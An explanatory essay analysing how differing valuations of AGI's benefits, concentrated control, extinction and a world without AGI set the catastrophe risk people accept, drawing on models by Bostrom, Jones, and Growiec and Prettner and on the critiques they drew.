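# How people's valuations of AGI shape the risks they accept in building it

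## The decision to help build AGI and its parts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Several companies are trying to build it, and some of their own staff think it could kill everyone. Much of the argument over whether to go ahead concerns how likely that is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, starts from the fact that even prominent researchers differ dramatically on the risk. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. Two people who accept the same odds can still make opposite decisions about joining an AGI project, because they disagree about how good success would be, how bad each kind of failure would be, or what will happen if nobody builds AGI.

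In September 2026, Jacob Coxon publicly resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, over the danger of racing to build superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right that people at the company really believe AI could kill all humans. Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within a decade, but he stayed. Their choices don't clearly show that they value AGI differently. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes no probability from Coxon, and the two men may disagree less about what the outcomes are worth than about what one researcher achieves by staying.

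### Terms

Definitions of AGI vary. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and proposes to score AI systems with the test batteries psychologists use on people. OpenAI's mission statement defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to press reports cited in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft counts AGI as achieved only when OpenAI has systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. Superintelligence, a further step, is AI that is far better than the best people at nearly every intellectual task. Many of the largest gains and losses people have in mind would come with superintelligence, so someone deciding about AGI usually has to decide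 about superintelligence too.

Shared success means that AGI works as intended and its benefits spread widely. Under concentrated control, AGI works as intended for very few people, and one person or a small group directs it with nobody else able to check them. OpenAI's founders were already arguing over that danger in 2017. In an AI takeover, AI systems hold decisive power and no human group does. A takeover might kill everyone or leave people alive with no say in what happens.

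A person judges each of these against a baseline, which is what they expect to happen if they do not build AGI, or if no one does. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that no baseline is free of risk, because about 170,000 people die every day and other technologies bring their own dangers. He likens building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

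People also disagree about whose interests count. The person-affecting view counts only people who already exist, while the impersonal view also counts people who may exist later. On the impersonal view, the loss from extinction includes every life that would have followed as well as the lives it ends. This can make an individual's interests differ from humanity's. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to gamble more.

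### The basic inequality

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes the standard rule for choosing under uncertainty as picking the act with the highest expected utility. An act's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

Set the baseline at zero. Let shared success be worth G (for gain), let concentrated control cost D, and let extinction cost L, all on one scale. Write c for the probability of concentrated control and x for the probability of extinction, so that shared success has the remaining probability, 1 − c − x. Going ahead then beats the baseline when

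(1 − c − x)G > cD + xL.

To find the highest c that a person will accept, move everything containing c to one side. This gives (1 − x)G − xL > c(G + D), and so

c < [(1 − x)G − xL] / (G + D).

If extinction is impossible (x = 0), the right-hand side becomes G/(G + D). If someone thinks concentrated control is as bad as success is good, they accept up to a 50% chance of it, and if they think it is nine times as bad, they accept up to 10%. Each of these limits is an acceptable-risk threshold, the highest probability of a bad outcome at which a person still prefers going ahead.

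Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, both put the chance of extinction at 10%, the harm of concentrated control at D = 10 and the harm of extinction at L = 20. They differ only in the value they place on success, which Ana sets at 10 and Ben at 2.

Ana's threshold is (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20)/(10 + 10) = 7/20, or 35%. For Ben, the numerator is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 20 = −0.2, which is negative, so he refuses even if there is no chance of concentrated control.

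| Value of success (G) | Highest acceptable c if x = 0 | Highest acceptable c if x = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (Ben) | 17% | none |
| 5 | 33% | 17% |
| 10 (Ana) | 50% | 35% |
| 50 | 83% | 72% |

The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured anyone's G. Only the ratios between G, D and L matter, so doubling all three wouldn't change the decision. But the example does show the source of a disagreement. Ben decides against helping because of the risk of extinction. If there were no risk of concentrated control, he would go ahead as long as the chance of extinction was below G/(G + L) = 2/22, about 9%, so a modest improvement in safety could change his mind. Telling him that success is likely wouldn't change it, since he and Ana already agree on that.

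What people expect from a world without AGI, the baseline, can affect the risk they accept as much as their values do. Suppose Ben keeps his opinion of all three outcomes but becomes convinced that a world without AGI will be 2 points worse than he had thought. Success is now 4 points above the baseline, concentrated control 8 below it and extinction 18 below it. His threshold rises from nothing to (0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 18)/12 = 15%. So two people can agree about AGI and rank its outcomes alike, but disagree about helping to build it because one of them expects a worse century without it.

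A threshold for acceptable risk is easy to confuse with a forecast. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson once gave his "Faust parameter", the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions, as perhaps as high as 0.02. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, written while he was working at OpenAI, Aaronson recounts that some readers took this for his estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. He then gave a separate estimate, also about 2%, that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction. In the terms used here, a threshold of 2% means that the loss weighs 49 times as much as the prize. Bostrom's threshold is 97%, for the different prize of a much longer life for people now living.

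Not everyone accepts the expected-value rule behind the arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022) sets out four challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that no common scale can compare, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. At least three of them apply to the decision to build AGI. A person may think that no number of extra years makes up for living under an unchecked ruler, in which case no finite D describes their view. Nobody has a precise value for c. And some people might refuse a gamble on everyone's survival even when the expected value favours it, and they would not see their refusal as a mistake.

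### Diminishing returns

Much of the disagreement over G comes down to how quickly good things lose their appeal as they pile up. If AGI brought a thousand more years of life, or a hundred times today's income, would that be a hundred times as good as a modest improvement? For most people, probably not. Economists usually describe this with the constant-relative-risk-aversion function, which assigns to an amount y of life or consumption the value

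u(y) = y^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ), or ln y when γ = 1.

The parameter γ (gamma) measures the curvature. Each further unit adds roughly y^(−γ), so with γ = 0 every unit counts the same, and with γ = 1 a unit added to ten is worth about a tenth as much as a unit added to one. The name reflects how a person with such preferences treats the same proportional gamble the same way at every level, whether it doubles ten years or a thousand.

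Bostrom offers as a test a coin flip in which heads doubles the rest of your life and tails kills you at once. With γ = 0, someone with 40 years left values a 50% chance of 80 years exactly as much as 40 years for certain, so one bonus year should be enough to make them flip. Few people would. With γ = 0.5, the function values y years at 2√y, which gives 12.6 for 40 years and 17.9 for 80. The flip is then worth half of 17.9, or 8.9, which is less than 12.6, so this person keeps the 40 years. They would take the doubling only if the risk of death were below about 29%. With γ = 0.26, which Bostrom takes as typical of the health-economics literature, they would accept a risk of up to about 40%.

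When γ is above 1, the function has a ceiling, which limits how much a promise of wealth can be worth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) sets the value of death at zero and adds a constant to the function so that being alive is better than being dead. With γ = 2, the value of consumption y is that constant minus 1/y. If today's consumption is 1, doubling it adds half a point, and infinite consumption adds only one point. Making an already rich future even richer therefore barely changes G for someone with this γ. Jones concludes that people with different γ or different incomes "will feel very differently about using A.I." The poor gain more from each extra unit of consumption and have less to lose than the rich.

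### Three decisions that people run together

Whether anyone should build AGI, whether a particular project should build it, and whether a person should take part in that project are separate questions. The same values can lead to a different answer for each, because each has its own baseline.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent years studying AI risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and left for Anthropic in November 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he says that no one should build superintelligence now, and he puts the probability that this technology destroys the entire human future in double digits. He does not think the medical and economic benefits justify the present level of risk, and he suspects that even an entirely selfish person would do better to wait a few years for safety research to advance. He is comparing building now with a world in which everyone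 holds off for a while, which is much better than a world that never gets the technology.

Carlsmith judges whether Anthropic should build superintelligence by comparison with a world in which the other companies carry on. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to develop it is that somebody else may do so anyway. He does not conclude that Anthropic should shut down unilaterally, though he thinks a time may come when it should drop out. He feels worse about the field when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he adds that one has to ask what its staff would be doing instead.

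Whether to take part depends on the difference one person makes. Suppose that the project goes ahead regardless and that one more employee changes the probabilities by small amounts, Δc and Δx. From the inequality, the change in expected value is

−Δc(G + D) − Δx(G + L).

The decision to join depends on what joining would change, not on the overall value of the project. Ben thinks the project is a bad bet, but if by joining he could cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 9.9%, he would gain 0.001 × 22 = 0.022 on his own scale, and he should consider it. A tenth of a percentage point is an enormous effect for one employee, but what matters here is whether he gains or loses. If his work also made the company more dominant and raised the chance of concentrated control by 0.2 percentage points, he would lose 0.002 × 12 = 0.024, which is more than he gained, and he would no longer have a case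 for joining. Ana fully supports the project, but she has no reason to join if somebody equally good would take the job instead.

Carlsmith starts by assuming that a new employee roughly strengthens whatever the institution is already doing. On this view, someone who joins a harmful institution should expect to do harm unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. He thinks there often is such a reason for people working on safety. He also grants that an act with good expected consequences may still be impermissible.

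One reader commented that Carlsmith's post read as a full justification for not working at Anthropic. But a low opinion of the enterprise doesn't settle what one person should do about it. The same reader's better objection was that Carlsmith had left out the option of working against the companies, for instance by working towards an international treaty. This objection concerns the personal baseline, because the formula compares joining with doing nothing, while a capable person who stays out of an AGI company would usually do something else.

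### Rivals and consent

The inequality treats c and x as fixed, but they aren't when developers have rivals. A developer who enters or speeds up may push the others to cut corners, raising the risk for all of them, and one who stops may only let someone worse take the lead. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to pace automated AI research deliberately. It describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. A person can therefore think the gamble is bad, wish nobody would take it, and still see reasons to take it first.

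This reasoning also leaves out other people's consent. G, D and L are specific to one person, but extinction would affect everyone. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The polls worded the question differently, and wanting slower progress is not the same as rejecting AGI, but these figures are hard to read as permission. Carlsmith, when he was about to join one of the companies, wrote that private firms should not have the power to expose everyone alive to such a danger. Ana may be consistent in accepting a 35% chance of concentrated control, but if she goes ahead, she imposes the same risk on Ben, who would not have accepted any.

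## What a longer life is worth to people alive today

The largest benefit AGI could bring to people alive today is probably a much longer life. If a superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, each of them would gain centuries of life, and a gain that large can outweigh a substantial risk of dying. Bostrom set out the most developed version of this argument in a working paper in February 2026. It shocked some readers because he had long argued for preventing human extinction for the sake of everyone who might live in future. In this paper he considers only people alive today, and he sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that the world is a simulation.

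### Surgery and Russian roulette

Several writers have compared building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks the comparison misleads, because someone who declines to play Russian roulette goes home healthy, while people who decline superintelligence will die anyway. He compares the choice instead to that of a patient with advanced coronary artery disease who is considering a bypass operation. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of a fatal heart attack that adds up over time. The operation carries a much larger risk on a single day, but if it succeeds, the patient gets many more years in better health.

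The patient also has to decide when to have the operation. A more skilful surgeon may become available next year, but the patient may not live that long. Similarly, safety research may make a later launch of AI less dangerous, but people will go on dying in the meantime.

The simplest version of the model leaves timing out and compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. Bostrom takes the average person to have about 40 years left, since global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. After a successful launch, he supposes, medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, roughly 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for 1/0.0007, or about 1,400, years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

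(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. The basic inequality gives the same answer. Success gains 1,360 years, extinction loses 40, and 1,360/(1,360 + 40) is 97%.

To allow for other lifespans and for changes in the quality of life, write m0 for the yearly risk of death without AGI and m1 for the yearly risk after a success. If the risk stays at m for ever, life expectancy is 1/m, so here m0 is 1/40 and m1 is 1/1,400. Let q0 and q1 be the quality of a year of life before and after. Never launching is then worth q0/m0 and a successful launch is worth q1/m1, so launching is better when (1 − x)(q1/m1) > q0/m0. Rearranging this gives Bostrom's general threshold:

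x < 1 − (q0·m1)/(q1·m0).

If life after AGI were twice as good as life now, the threshold would rise to 98.6%, and if it were ten times as good, to 99.7%. The number of extra years matters much more. If superintelligence failed to stop ageing and added only 20 years, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. Two people with identical values could therefore have thresholds more than 60 percentage points apart because one of them doubts that medicine can defeat ageing, even with superintelligence.

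In this model x is the probability of extinction. Bostrom notes that the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher than 97%, plausibly even 100%, because people might survive the launch of a misaligned superintelligence (one with goals its makers did not intend). This reasoning depends on the survivors having good lives. The model includes no outcome worse than death, so the 97% figure doesn't account for the fear of living under an unchecked ruler, human or artificial.

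### How long to wait for a safer launch

Never launching is an extreme alternative. A more realistic one is to launch later, after more safety research. In the next model the risk of catastrophe starts at p0, and safety work removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year. Bostrom converts this into a continuous rate r = −ln(1 − g), so that the risk after t years is p(t) = p0·e^(−rt). Someone alive today can then expect to live for

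E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p(t))/m1

more years if the launch comes at time t. The part before the plus sign counts the years people live before the launch. The part after it multiplies the chance of still being alive at the launch by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years that would follow. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

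p* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r).

Suppose that safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, which makes p* about 19%. When the risk is 50%, waiting a year lowers it by 5 percentage points but carries a 2.5% chance of dying of something else first, so waiting is worthwhile. Once the risk has fallen to 19%, another year lowers it by only about 2 points, which roughly offsets the danger of dying first. The best wait is 9.4 years if the initial risk is 50% and 8 months if it is 20%. If the initial risk is 5%, it is best to launch immediately.

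Both faster and slower safety research can mean an earlier launch. If safety work halves the risk every year, someone who starts with a 50% risk should wait 3.9 years and launch when the risk is about 3%. If it removes only 1% of the risk each year, the same person should launch immediately, because waiting reduces the risk so little. Very long delays require a very high initial risk and progress that is slow but still worth waiting for. At an initial risk of 99% and progress of 0.1% a year, the wait is 58 years.

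A delay of nine years sounds cautious, but in this model it ends with a launch that has a 19% chance of killing everyone.

### Discounting, better lives and diminishing returns

So far the model treats a person's thousandth year as worth as much as their next one. Bostrom then adds three assumptions one at a time, keeping the earlier ones. The waits in this table are his, for safety work that removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. The last column uses his formulas to apply the same assumptions to the choice between launching now and never launching.

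| Assumptions | Wait if initial risk is 20% | Wait if it is 50% | Wait if it is 80% | Highest acceptable risk, now or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 97% |
| Adding a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 44% |
| Adding life twice as good after AGI | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 72% |
| Adding diminishing returns (γ = 0.26) | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 61% |

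With a 3% discount rate, a year of life loses about 3% of its value for each year that it lies in the future. The 1,400 years are then worth the equivalent of about 33, and the 40 years that people can expect anyway are worth about 18. This lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to 1 − 18.2/32.6, or 44%. If safety makes no progress, discounting also changes the best response to a 50% risk from launching at once to never launching. Bostrom concludes that checks like this one shift his recommendations without overturning the basic result. That's fair for the recommended waits, most of which change by a year or two in this table. But discounting at 3% cuts the acceptable risk by more than half, and people differ in how much they care about their own distant future, which is a matter of taste.

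If AGI would improve life as well as lengthen it, the best launch date is earlier, and a higher discount rate can bring it forward rather than push it back. With an initial risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% extends the best wait from 10.4 years to 12.5 if AGI only lengthens life. If AGI also doubles the quality of life, the same change cuts the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7, because a more impatient person puts more weight on reaching the better life soon.

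Even if life after AGI were infinitely good, launching at once would be best only if the risk were below about 34%, given a 3% discount rate and 10% progress a year. Above that level, waiting is better because that life would still be available in a few years, and the delay would raise people's chance of reaching it by more than the danger of dying first would lower it.

Diminishing returns do less damage to the case than one might expect. On the simple model without discounting, the threshold for someone with curvature γ is

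1 − (40/1,400)^(1 − γ).

The highest acceptable risk is about 93% with γ = 0.26 and about 83% with γ = 0.5. The same person can refuse to flip a coin for double their remaining life and still accept a risk of 80% or more here, because the prize is 35 times their remaining life instead of double. The threshold drops quickly only as γ gets close to 1, and is about 30% at γ = 0.9.

The health-economics studies behind Bostrom's γ typically find that the value of a lifespan grows with its length raised to a power between 0.65 and 0.85, which puts γ between 0.15 and 0.35. These studies estimate how people value lives of ordinary length, and their results may not hold for lives of 1,400 years, because someone who would welcome another decade may not want another thousand years.

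### A short pause once AGI exists

Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety research when AGI first becomes available, because researchers will then be able to study the real system and use it in their work. In his fuller model, safety work removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI exists and 25% a year for the next year. The rate then drops to 5% or 10% a year for five years, and to 2% a year after that.

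If AGI were available today and the middle rate were 5%, the best pause before deploying it would be 3.6 months for an initial risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80%. These pauses all end exactly when one of the assumed phases ends, so they are a poor guide to how long a real pause should last. More generally, a pause is worth most just after AGI arrives, when each month of work removes the most risk. Even so, 1.3 years of the assumed progress only about halves the risk, so someone who began at 50% would launch at about 26%.

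If people can also choose how fast to develop AGI, speeding up is often the best choice in the model. Bostrom sums up the policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning develop AGI quickly, then pause before launching it. For example, if AGI is five years away, the initial risk is 20% and safety work removes 10% of it a year until then, the best plan is to get AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule.

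He also models a pause in which developers test the system as they go. Because a dangerous system tends to fail the tests and a fairly safe one tends to pass, the best plan is to let the results determine when to launch rather than fix a date in advance. In one scenario, testing doubles the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the pause by two years and slightly raises the risk. Tests can help in this way only if the people in charge are willing to hold back a system that fails.

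On this argument, hurrying towards AGI makes sense only if somebody pauses at the end. Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive when the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, but he puts current leads at a few months, which is shorter than most of the pauses he calculates. Governments could impose longer pauses, but he warns that these might drive the work to less scrupulous developers, strengthen authoritarian control or harden into a permanent ban. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

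### Why the best date differs from person to person

If the only choice is to launch AGI now or never, age hardly matters. The risk threshold is 99% for someone with 10 years left to live and 96% for someone with 60. Age matters much more once waiting is possible, because the older person is more likely to die during the wait. Suppose that both face an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, and that both want to live as long as possible. According to the formula for p*, the older person should launch when the risk reaches about 48%, after four months, and the younger one should wait nearly 13 years, until it reaches about 13%.

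The contrast is even greater for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, whose yearly risk of death already equals the one the model assumes for everyone after AGI. As long as they stay young, a delay does not shorten their expected lifespan, so any safety progress is a reason to wait.

Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick, the poor and the miserable should generally prefer earlier dates for AGI than the young and comfortable. People whose lives are bad now have less to lose and more to gain. Many ethical theories give extra weight to benefits for the worst off (prioritarianism), and he argues that this weighting favours an earlier date for society as a whole. He also finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger, so they have less time to wait.

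This argument depends on the poor receiving the treatments. The models assume that everyone who survives the launch gets a long life, and one reader of the forum where Bostrom posted the paper asked how likely that was. If one person in ten got 1,400 years and the rest kept their 40, average life expectancy after a success would be 176 years and the threshold would fall from 97% to 77%. If only one in a hundred did, the threshold would be about 25%, and the other ninety-nine would have risked their lives without gaining any years. Bostrom leaves who gets the benefits outside the paper's scope.

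People also care about each other. An old woman who would gain from an early launch may want a later one for the sake of her grandchildren, who can wait decades for it. Bostrom accepts this but points out that her grandchildren may want an earlier launch so that she lives to see it. He thinks these preferences roughly cancel out. That may be true across a population, but it's no reason for the grandmother to ignore her own preference when she decides what to support.

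On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, it is bad to die before about seventy, but living far beyond that age does a person little further good. That removes most of the gain from a longer life. A 30-year-old who can already expect to reach seventy would get nothing from the extra centuries, and if AGI also doubled the quality of life, their threshold in the simple model would fall from 98.6% to 50%. The view also shifts concern towards the young, who could lose the decades that the old have already had. Bostrom concedes that anyone who holds it should want AGI significantly later.

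He rejects the view because he thinks people who hold it confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. Someone whose health was restored, and whose friends could also expect to live on, might want their eightieth year as much as their thirtieth. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people value their lives, even in poor health, and that others underestimate how much. But the patients were asked about only one year at the end of a life of normal length, so the study doesn't show whether anyone would value their nine-hundredth year.

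### Objections and replies

One forum critic argued that Bostrom had modelled somebody over 60, perhaps with cancer, and called the result the interest of humanity. The arithmetic partly supports this. Bostrom's model assumes a constant risk of death that leaves people 40 years on average, which is a risk of 2.5% a year. The 170,000 daily deaths he cites come to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population, because most people alive today will die decades from now. The model therefore makes a short delay look about three times as deadly as it is. If safety work removes 10% of the risk from AGI annually, the model favours some delay over an immediate launch only when that risk is above 19%. With the real death rate for the first year, the threshold falls to about 6%.

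The same critic complained that the paper neglects the chance of extending life without superintelligence. Another reader called this unfair, since Bostrom does model a fall in ordinary mortality. If the death rate dropped to its post-AGI level as soon as AGI became available, the best pause at a 50% risk would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3 in the scenario where AGI is available today, and to 14.9 with a discount rate of 1.5%. He also describes a case in which foreseeable progress against ageing could justify waiting 50 years. The critic answered that Bostrom never estimates how likely such progress is, although he admits that it could change the best date considerably. Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine would be a good way to reduce the harm of waiting, but said that progress had been slow so far. He still gave no estimate, so a reader who is optimistic about medicine has good reason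 to prefer a later date than the main tables give.

The best-known objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom writes that the probability of doom can be read more generally as the expected fraction of the population that dies. A forum commenter pointed out that, in the simple model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is therefore exactly as good as a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that plan monstrous. The commenter added that the gamble is worse than the plan for anyone who cares even slightly about the future, because the surviving 3% could have descendants.

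Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and that it would be misleading to say the model makes a 97% risk acceptable. He built the other models because the simple one leaves out diminishing returns and the distribution of benefits. He also thought there might be a moral difference between killing people chosen by lot and allowing a technology to proceed. The lottery would also leave some people with 1,400 years and others with none, which matters to those who care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

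His reply addresses the 97% figure but not the comparison itself. The commenter pointed out that the later models have the same structure with smaller numbers. With an initial risk of 50% and safety progress of 5% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 32%, and killing a third of humanity to benefit the rest is monstrous too. Someone who thinks the gamble is acceptable but the killing isn't must believe that something besides expected years of life matters, such as the difference between killing people and exposing them to a risk. They therefore can't base the decision on the models alone.

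Other critics reject the starting point. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper leaves out future people altogether and ignores much of what existing people want. He suspects, though he cites no survey, that an average person would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom partly anticipates this in the paper, where he notes that people's stated preferences may differ from their interests because they misjudge the risk or the benefits. But Häggström calls it paternalism to give people longer lives at a risk they would refuse, and he faults the paper for not mentioning consent.

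Häggström also calls Bostrom's statement that he is only exploring one perspective "a kind of deniability clause". Häggström correctly notes that the paper includes cases where an immediate launch is best even at a 95% risk, but in the main tables this happens only when safety makes no progress and nobody discounts the future.

Answering a similar complaint on the forum, Bostrom said he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He sees it as one component of a more plausible ethics, like a faction in a "moral parliament", and thinks it useful to work out what each faction implies. This is a normal way to do philosophy, but a reader may remember the surgery analogy and the 97% figure and forget that both depend on one faction's view.

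Another criticism was that the same reasoning would have led every earlier generation to risk human extinction for a small chance of immortality. Under the simple model, a 3% chance of success would have been enough to justify the risk. Bostrom answered that real societies are even less generous to future people than critics suppose, since governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who might live centuries from now. His critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist.

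The distinction greatly affects the results. One commenter proposed testing the model on people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for all future generations. In the version that counts only years of life, with an initial risk of 50% and safety progress of 10% a year, these people could wait about 19.6 years instead of 9.4, which would cut the risk of extinction at launch from 19% to about 6%.

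## What growth, knowledge and future generations are worth

People want other things from AGI besides a longer life. Economists usually think first of growth, some scientists of what a superintelligence could discover, and many philosophers of the people who might live in the distant future. Each hope justifies a different amount of risk. Published estimates of the acceptable risk range from a fraction of a percent to more than one in three, partly because of modelling choices that have little to do with anyone's values.

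### Growth at a yearly risk of extinction

Jones asks how long a society should run an advanced AI if each year of use raises everyone's consumption by 10%, about five times the usual American growth rate, but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone.

Whether another year of AI is worth having depends on what a year of life is worth. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies about $250,000. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth v years of consumption, where v is about six. The loss from another year of AI is 1% of v and the gain is 10% of a year's consumption, so it is worth having as long as v is below 10.

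As people get richer, v rises, because they would lose more by dying and extra money matters less to them. How fast v rises depends on γ, the curvature of the utility function, and on ū, a constant Jones adds to that function so that life is worth more than death. He sets today's American consumption to 1 and chooses ū so that v is 6 at that level, so ū is 6 when γ = 1 and 7 when γ = 2.

With γ = 1, v is 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 only when people are 55 times as rich as now. That takes 40 years of 10% growth, over which a 1% annual risk of extinction adds up to 33%. With γ = 2, v is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when people are just 57% richer. The society should then stop after 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4%. With γ = 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, with a total risk of 2%.

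If the AI is twice as dangerous, with a 2% chance of extinction each year, it is worth running only while v is below 5. But v is already 6, so the society should never switch it on, whatever the value of γ. Doubling the yearly risk would therefore take someone with γ = 1 from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to accepting none. Jones says that he made up both yearly risks, and nobody can tell which is closer to the truth.

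### Why infinite wealth adds so little

In Jones's second model, people face a one-time risk of extinction when they launch the AI, and if they survive, consumption grows faster forever. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year, and 1% of people die each year. Discounting and mortality together reduce the weight of future years by 2% a year.

When γ = 2, no amount of money can make a year of life worth more than 7. A value of 7 every year, with its weight falling 2% a year, adds up to 7/0.02 = 350. A year of life is now worth 6, and the gap of 1 shrinks as people get richer. With 2% growth, the total shortfall is 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25, so a future without AI is worth 325. With 10% growth, the shortfall is only 1/0.12, or about 8, so a future with AI is worth about 342. The highest acceptable risk is then 1 − 325/342, or 4.9%.

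If AI made everyone infinitely rich overnight, the shortfall would vanish and the future would be worth 350, but the threshold would rise only to 1 − 325/350, or 7.1%. Money can provide at most 7 points, and an average American already has 6 of them. Extinction would take away all 6, while infinite wealth would add just 1, some of which ordinary growth would supply anyway.

When γ is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, and infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction. This result, which Jones finds unappealing, is one reason to doubt that such a low γ describes anyone's attitude to vast wealth.

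Longer lives are different, because the ceiling applies to the value of each year and not to the number of years. If AI halved the death rate to 0.5%, the weight of future years would fall by 1.5% a year instead of 2%. With 10% growth, the future would be worth about 458, and the threshold would jump to 1 − 325/458, or 29%. These are the thresholds Jones reports:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the deaths |
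|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

For anyone with a γ of 2 or more, halving the death rate is a far better reason to take the risk than infinite wealth. Someone who says prosperity justifies a 20% risk probably either is also counting on better medicine or has an unusually low γ.

Caring more about the distant future can move the threshold in either direction. Jones lowers the discount rate until future years count almost as much as present ones. If AI brings infinite wealth but no medical progress, the threshold for γ = 2 drops from 7.1% to 3.1%, because the future that extinction would destroy now counts for more. If AI also halves the death rate, the threshold rises to 91%, partly because the model keeps the birth rate the same, so longer lives make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler version with a fixed number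 of births each year, doubling lifespans doubles the population, and the threshold is 50%. Both the 91% and 50% results count a larger population as a benefit in itself, which someone with a person-affecting view would reject.

In Jones's model, as in Bostrom's simple one, a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, a view that would lower all of these thresholds.

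### A similar model with a much lower threshold

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much risk a benevolent planner, an imaginary decision-maker who cares only about human welfare, would accept. In their model, AI takes over the main economic and political decisions. If its goals match human interests, growth rises from 1.75% to as much as 30% a year. If they don't, everyone dies immediately. With a 3% discount rate and γ = 1, the planner accepts up to a 45% risk of extinction. With γ = 1.5, which they consider realistic, the limit is 0.28%.

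The second figure is lower than Jones's limit of 1.9%, even though Jones assumes a smaller increase in growth and a higher γ of 3, which should make people more cautious. Most of the difference comes from what counts as a life of no value. Growiec and Prettner have no equivalent of Jones's constant. They give zero value to a life at the minimum consumption needed to survive, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With γ = 1.5, people are then already 99.5% of the way to the ceiling, so growth can add almost nothing. The same assumption makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's paper.

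Replacing only their zero point with Jones's constant raises the limit for γ = 1.5 from 0.28% to about 16%. With γ = 1, the limit rises only from 45% to 59%. The 0.28% figure is weak evidence that faster growth can't justify a 1% risk, because it depends on a value of life about 70 times higher than people's behaviour suggests.

The estimates of what safety is worth are more robust. With γ = 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction, and with Jones's constant the figure would still be about 80%. At 30% growth, consumption would regain its starting level within about seven years, so these sacrifices are less extreme than they sound, but they are still far more than the world spends on AI safety.

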